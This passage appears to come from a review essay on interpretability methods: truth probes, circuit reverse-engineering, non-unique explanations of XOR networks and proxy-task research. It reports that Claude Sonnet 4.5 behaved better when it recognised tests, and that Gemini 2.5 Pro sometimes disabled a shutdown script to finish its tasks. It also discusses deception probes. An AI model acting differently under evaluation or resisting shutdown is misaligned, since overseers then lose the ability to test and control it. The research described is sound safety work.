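A uniform representation of truth matters partly because it helps people interpret the model. A model with a separate code for truth in each subject would still track truth in some sense, but nobody could read its beliefs about a new subject. The method also affects how uniform a representation looks. Marks and Tegmark's probes worked better at later layers for statements joined by "and" or "or", so a method that chose the layer to suit the statement might find uniformity that a method using a single direction would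 miss.

Use is the hardest requirement to test, because the effect of a belief depends on other factors, such as goals. An honest adviser and a con artist both benefit from knowing the facts, but they say different things. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers edited the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and the model then recommended the newspaper, that would be evidence of use.

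Marks and Tegmark's edits passed an easier test, since their prompts only asked the model whether a statement was true or false. Anthropic's experiment, which replaced "spider" with "ant", is closer to the umbrella example because the model had to work out the number of legs from the edited information. But that edit changed which animal the model represented, not whether the model treated a claim as true.

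### Taking the computation apart

Someone could know everything a model represents without knowing how it gets from one representation to the next. Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain that process. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) traces the programme to 2020 work by Chris Olah and colleagues and describes its aim as reverse-engineering a network into a simple algorithm that people can follow. Such an explanation must identify the algorithm and where in the network each step takes place.

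In their example, a vision network recognises rectangles. Some of its parts detect edges, others detect right angles, and a last part checks for four right angles. A probe for right angles would establish only one step of this algorithm. The programme also assumes that such an algorithm exists and that a small part of the network, called a circuit, carries it out.

Suppose that τ translates activations into the algorithm's variables. For every step, translating the network's result should then give the same answer as translating first and running the algorithm:

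τ(network step(h)) = algorithm step(τ(h))

Barbiero and colleagues' definition of an interpretable model has the same form but compares only the final outputs, whereas here the two routes must also agree at each intermediate step. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field, describes greater assurance about AI systems' future behavior as a hope, but says the methods need conceptual and practical improvements first.

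The word "mechanistic" is also ambiguous. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, distinguish four uses. The narrow technical use requires a causal claim, while the broad technical use covers any study of a model's internals. The other two are cultural, and the narrower of them refers to a particular movement. A probe that reads Othello boards is mechanistic only in the broad technical sense, whereas an edit to the model's internals that changes its moves supports a causal claim. *What did scheming mech interp mean pre 2023*, a post for newcomers to AI safety, warns that the term has changed meaning, and a commenter cites a 2026 workshop as evidence that the term now covers linear probes. Anyone who says that mechanistic interpretability has succeeded or failed should therefore specify which sense they mean.

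### Helping with a task

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, gave up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI. It chooses a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and should track progress on the problem, then tries the simplest methods first. Team members don't claim that all of this work is still mechanistic interpretability, and the label matters little to them.

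Their main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, apparently because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They could do this without knowing the algorithm the model uses to recognise tests.

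The team's own experience with sparse autoencoders supported the same view. In 2024 it had mostly measured how well autoencoders rebuilt activations with few features, and it later concluded that it had learned little from these scores. It learned more from practical tasks. For instance, it had expected probes built on sparse features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team still considers autoencoders useful for discovery.

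Sometimes the simplest way to understand a model's behavior is to read its written reasoning and change its instructions, without examining activations. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script so that it could finish a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers stated that shutdown took priority over everything else, it always complied.

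### Is unused information a finding about the model?

Ravichander and colleagues' probes found tense in networks that didn't need it for their task. The probes were right about what the activations contained, but they didn't reveal how the networks did the task, which is a problem for anyone who considers decoding enough to understand a model. It seems reasonable to call decodable information a finding about a model's contents, provided that probes do less well on an untrained network, and to wait for evidence from an intervention before calling it a finding about how the model works.

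Decoding could still be a quick way to predict which properties a model uses, if models mostly use what probes can easily read. The amnesic probing experiments found no relationship between how easily a probe can read a property and how much the model uses it, but they covered too few properties to be conclusive.

A study of several dozen properties could settle whether a model relies more on the properties that a probe decodes more easily. It would need a precise eraser at every layer and Harding's check that other properties survive the erasure. If erasing the most decodable properties did the most damage, a probe would be a sensible first screen. If there were still no correlation between decodability and damage, a high probe score would be no evidence that the model uses a property.

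### Can there be more than one right explanation?

A reverse engineer who finds an algorithm that passes every test may be wrong to conclude that it is the network's algorithm. For example, suppose a small network computes the XOR function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network computes u = A + B and v = max(0, A + B − 1), and then outputs u − 2v.

| A, B | u | v | Output |
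|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

We can read u as "at least one input is 1" and v as "both are". The last step could then be either "u and not v" or "u or v but not both", because the two rules disagree only when u is 0 and v is 1, and no input produces that combination. We can choose between them by editing u to 0 and v to 1. The network then outputs −2, which is closer to 0, the result of "u and not v", than to 1, the result of the other rule.

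Méloux and colleagues checked whether the tests used in interpretability research always narrow the possible explanations of a network down to one. They trained networks small enough that they could search these explanations extensively. In a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, they found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. The circuits had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

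They also started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that behave like its variables when an experimenter intervenes on them. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So the usual interventions don't always single out one explanation as neatly as they do in the toy example.

When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that begins with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that begins with algorithms. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one.

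These numbers probably exaggerate the problem for language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from a little added noise, so a wrong explanation can fail on only a few inputs. When networks had to compute several functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions, and a language model has to do far more than that. Two circuits that can each compute XOR may also both be real, much as Othello-GPT seems to have more than one way of finding legal moves.

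But hundreds of interpretations of the same circuit are harder to dismiss. The problem also persisted with more realistic data. In a larger network trained on handwritten zeros and ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Whether it matters that a network can have more than one explanation depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, which posit different entities but make the same predictions. Choosing between two explanations of a network is a matter of convenience if they agree under every possible intervention. But if they agree only on the cases tried so far, one may fail in a new situation, and people who want assurances about safety need to know which.

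Researchers could test whether uniqueness is a realistic demand by repeating the count on small transformers trained for many tasks, with stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Uniqueness would be realistic if only one explanation then passed, apart from differences in naming. If thousands still passed, researchers should stop speaking of *the* algorithm. The same question arises for sparse autoencoders in large models, since separate training runs produce different dictionaries.

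### Who should supply the concepts?

Researchers use supervised probes to look for people's concepts in a model, while reverse engineers look for the units the model computes with. The clearest case where this difference mattered is the switch from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours" in Othello-GPT. However, people proposed both sets of labels, then found which set fitted by examining and editing the model's activations.

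That procedure works only if somebody thinks of the right concept. Harding expects that some properties experimenters should control for will be "alien", with no obvious counterpart among existing concepts. Unsupervised methods could find those. Herrmann and Levinstein would reply that a representation nobody can measure or interpret can't usefully play the role of belief, whatever it does inside the model. On this view, whether a model has a belief depends partly on the people measuring it. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this because they want a standard that is useful in practice.

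The comparisons of autoencoders with labelled probes favour human labels for concepts that already have names, but very few comparisons cover unnamed concepts. Researchers could train several autoencoders, keep only the features that appear in all of them, and predict how editing each feature will change the model's output on unfamiliar text. If those predictions were more accurate than predictions based on directions fitted to human labels, that would be a strong reason to take concepts from the model instead of from human labels.

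### Can success on a task replace understanding?

Google DeepMind's team accepts that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit reasoning such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark but miss careful deception. In a milder case, Natarajan and colleagues found that deception probes of one design did very well on some tests but worse than chance on another.

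The Sonnet 4.5 result has a similar weakness. The direction for evaluation awareness might also contain something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it would cause the misaligned behaviour instead of revealing it. The team mentions this possibility and doubts that it happened. It is still worth checking, because Noël found that such directions vary greatly with the wording of the prompts. The result would be much more convincing if subtracting directions from many wordings consistently raised the rate of misaligned behaviour to about 8%.

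Some critics think the practical turn will entirely displace work aimed at understanding models. They argue that research on activations takes a lot of resources, and that if it has to compete on a metric with methods that need far fewer, only the work that beats the baseline will survive, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. One critic says natural language autoencoders offer neither understanding nor usefulness, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced an explanation, and the explanation may describe reasoning that never took place. The critic is right about tracing but too harsh about usefulness, since these explanations helped Anthropic find faulty training data.

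The team replies that proxy tasks can test understanding too. For example, researchers can predict what an edit will do and then try it, or look for a goal that colleagues have hidden in a model.

Other critics defend basic science, arguing that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be useful for, and that a rule requiring research to show practical promise within weeks might have stopped them. The team concedes that undirected work may produce the biggest breakthroughs and wants part of the field to continue it, but thinks too many researchers already prefer it. Long-standing sceptics of the ambitious programme make the opposite complaint, that its disappointments were foreseeable years ago.

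The best argument for full reverse engineering is that people can predict a system's behaviour in untested conditions only if they know how the whole system works. If so, a detector built on a known mechanism should stay more accurate when the texts change than one fitted to examples. The disappointing results with sparse probes are only weak evidence against this, because a handful of labelled features is much less than a full mechanism.

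A fairer test would begin with a behaviour whose circuit researchers have already worked out. They would build one detector from the circuit and fit another to examples, check that both did equally well on familiar inputs, and then compare them on inputs of a new kind. If only the detector built from the circuit kept working, the two would differ in an important way that the original task did not reveal. If both failed, reverse engineering would look much less promising as a route to safety. The rules that Singh and colleagues found in Othello-GPT's neurons would be a good place to start, since they are explicit and researchers can generate as many unfamiliar positions as they need.
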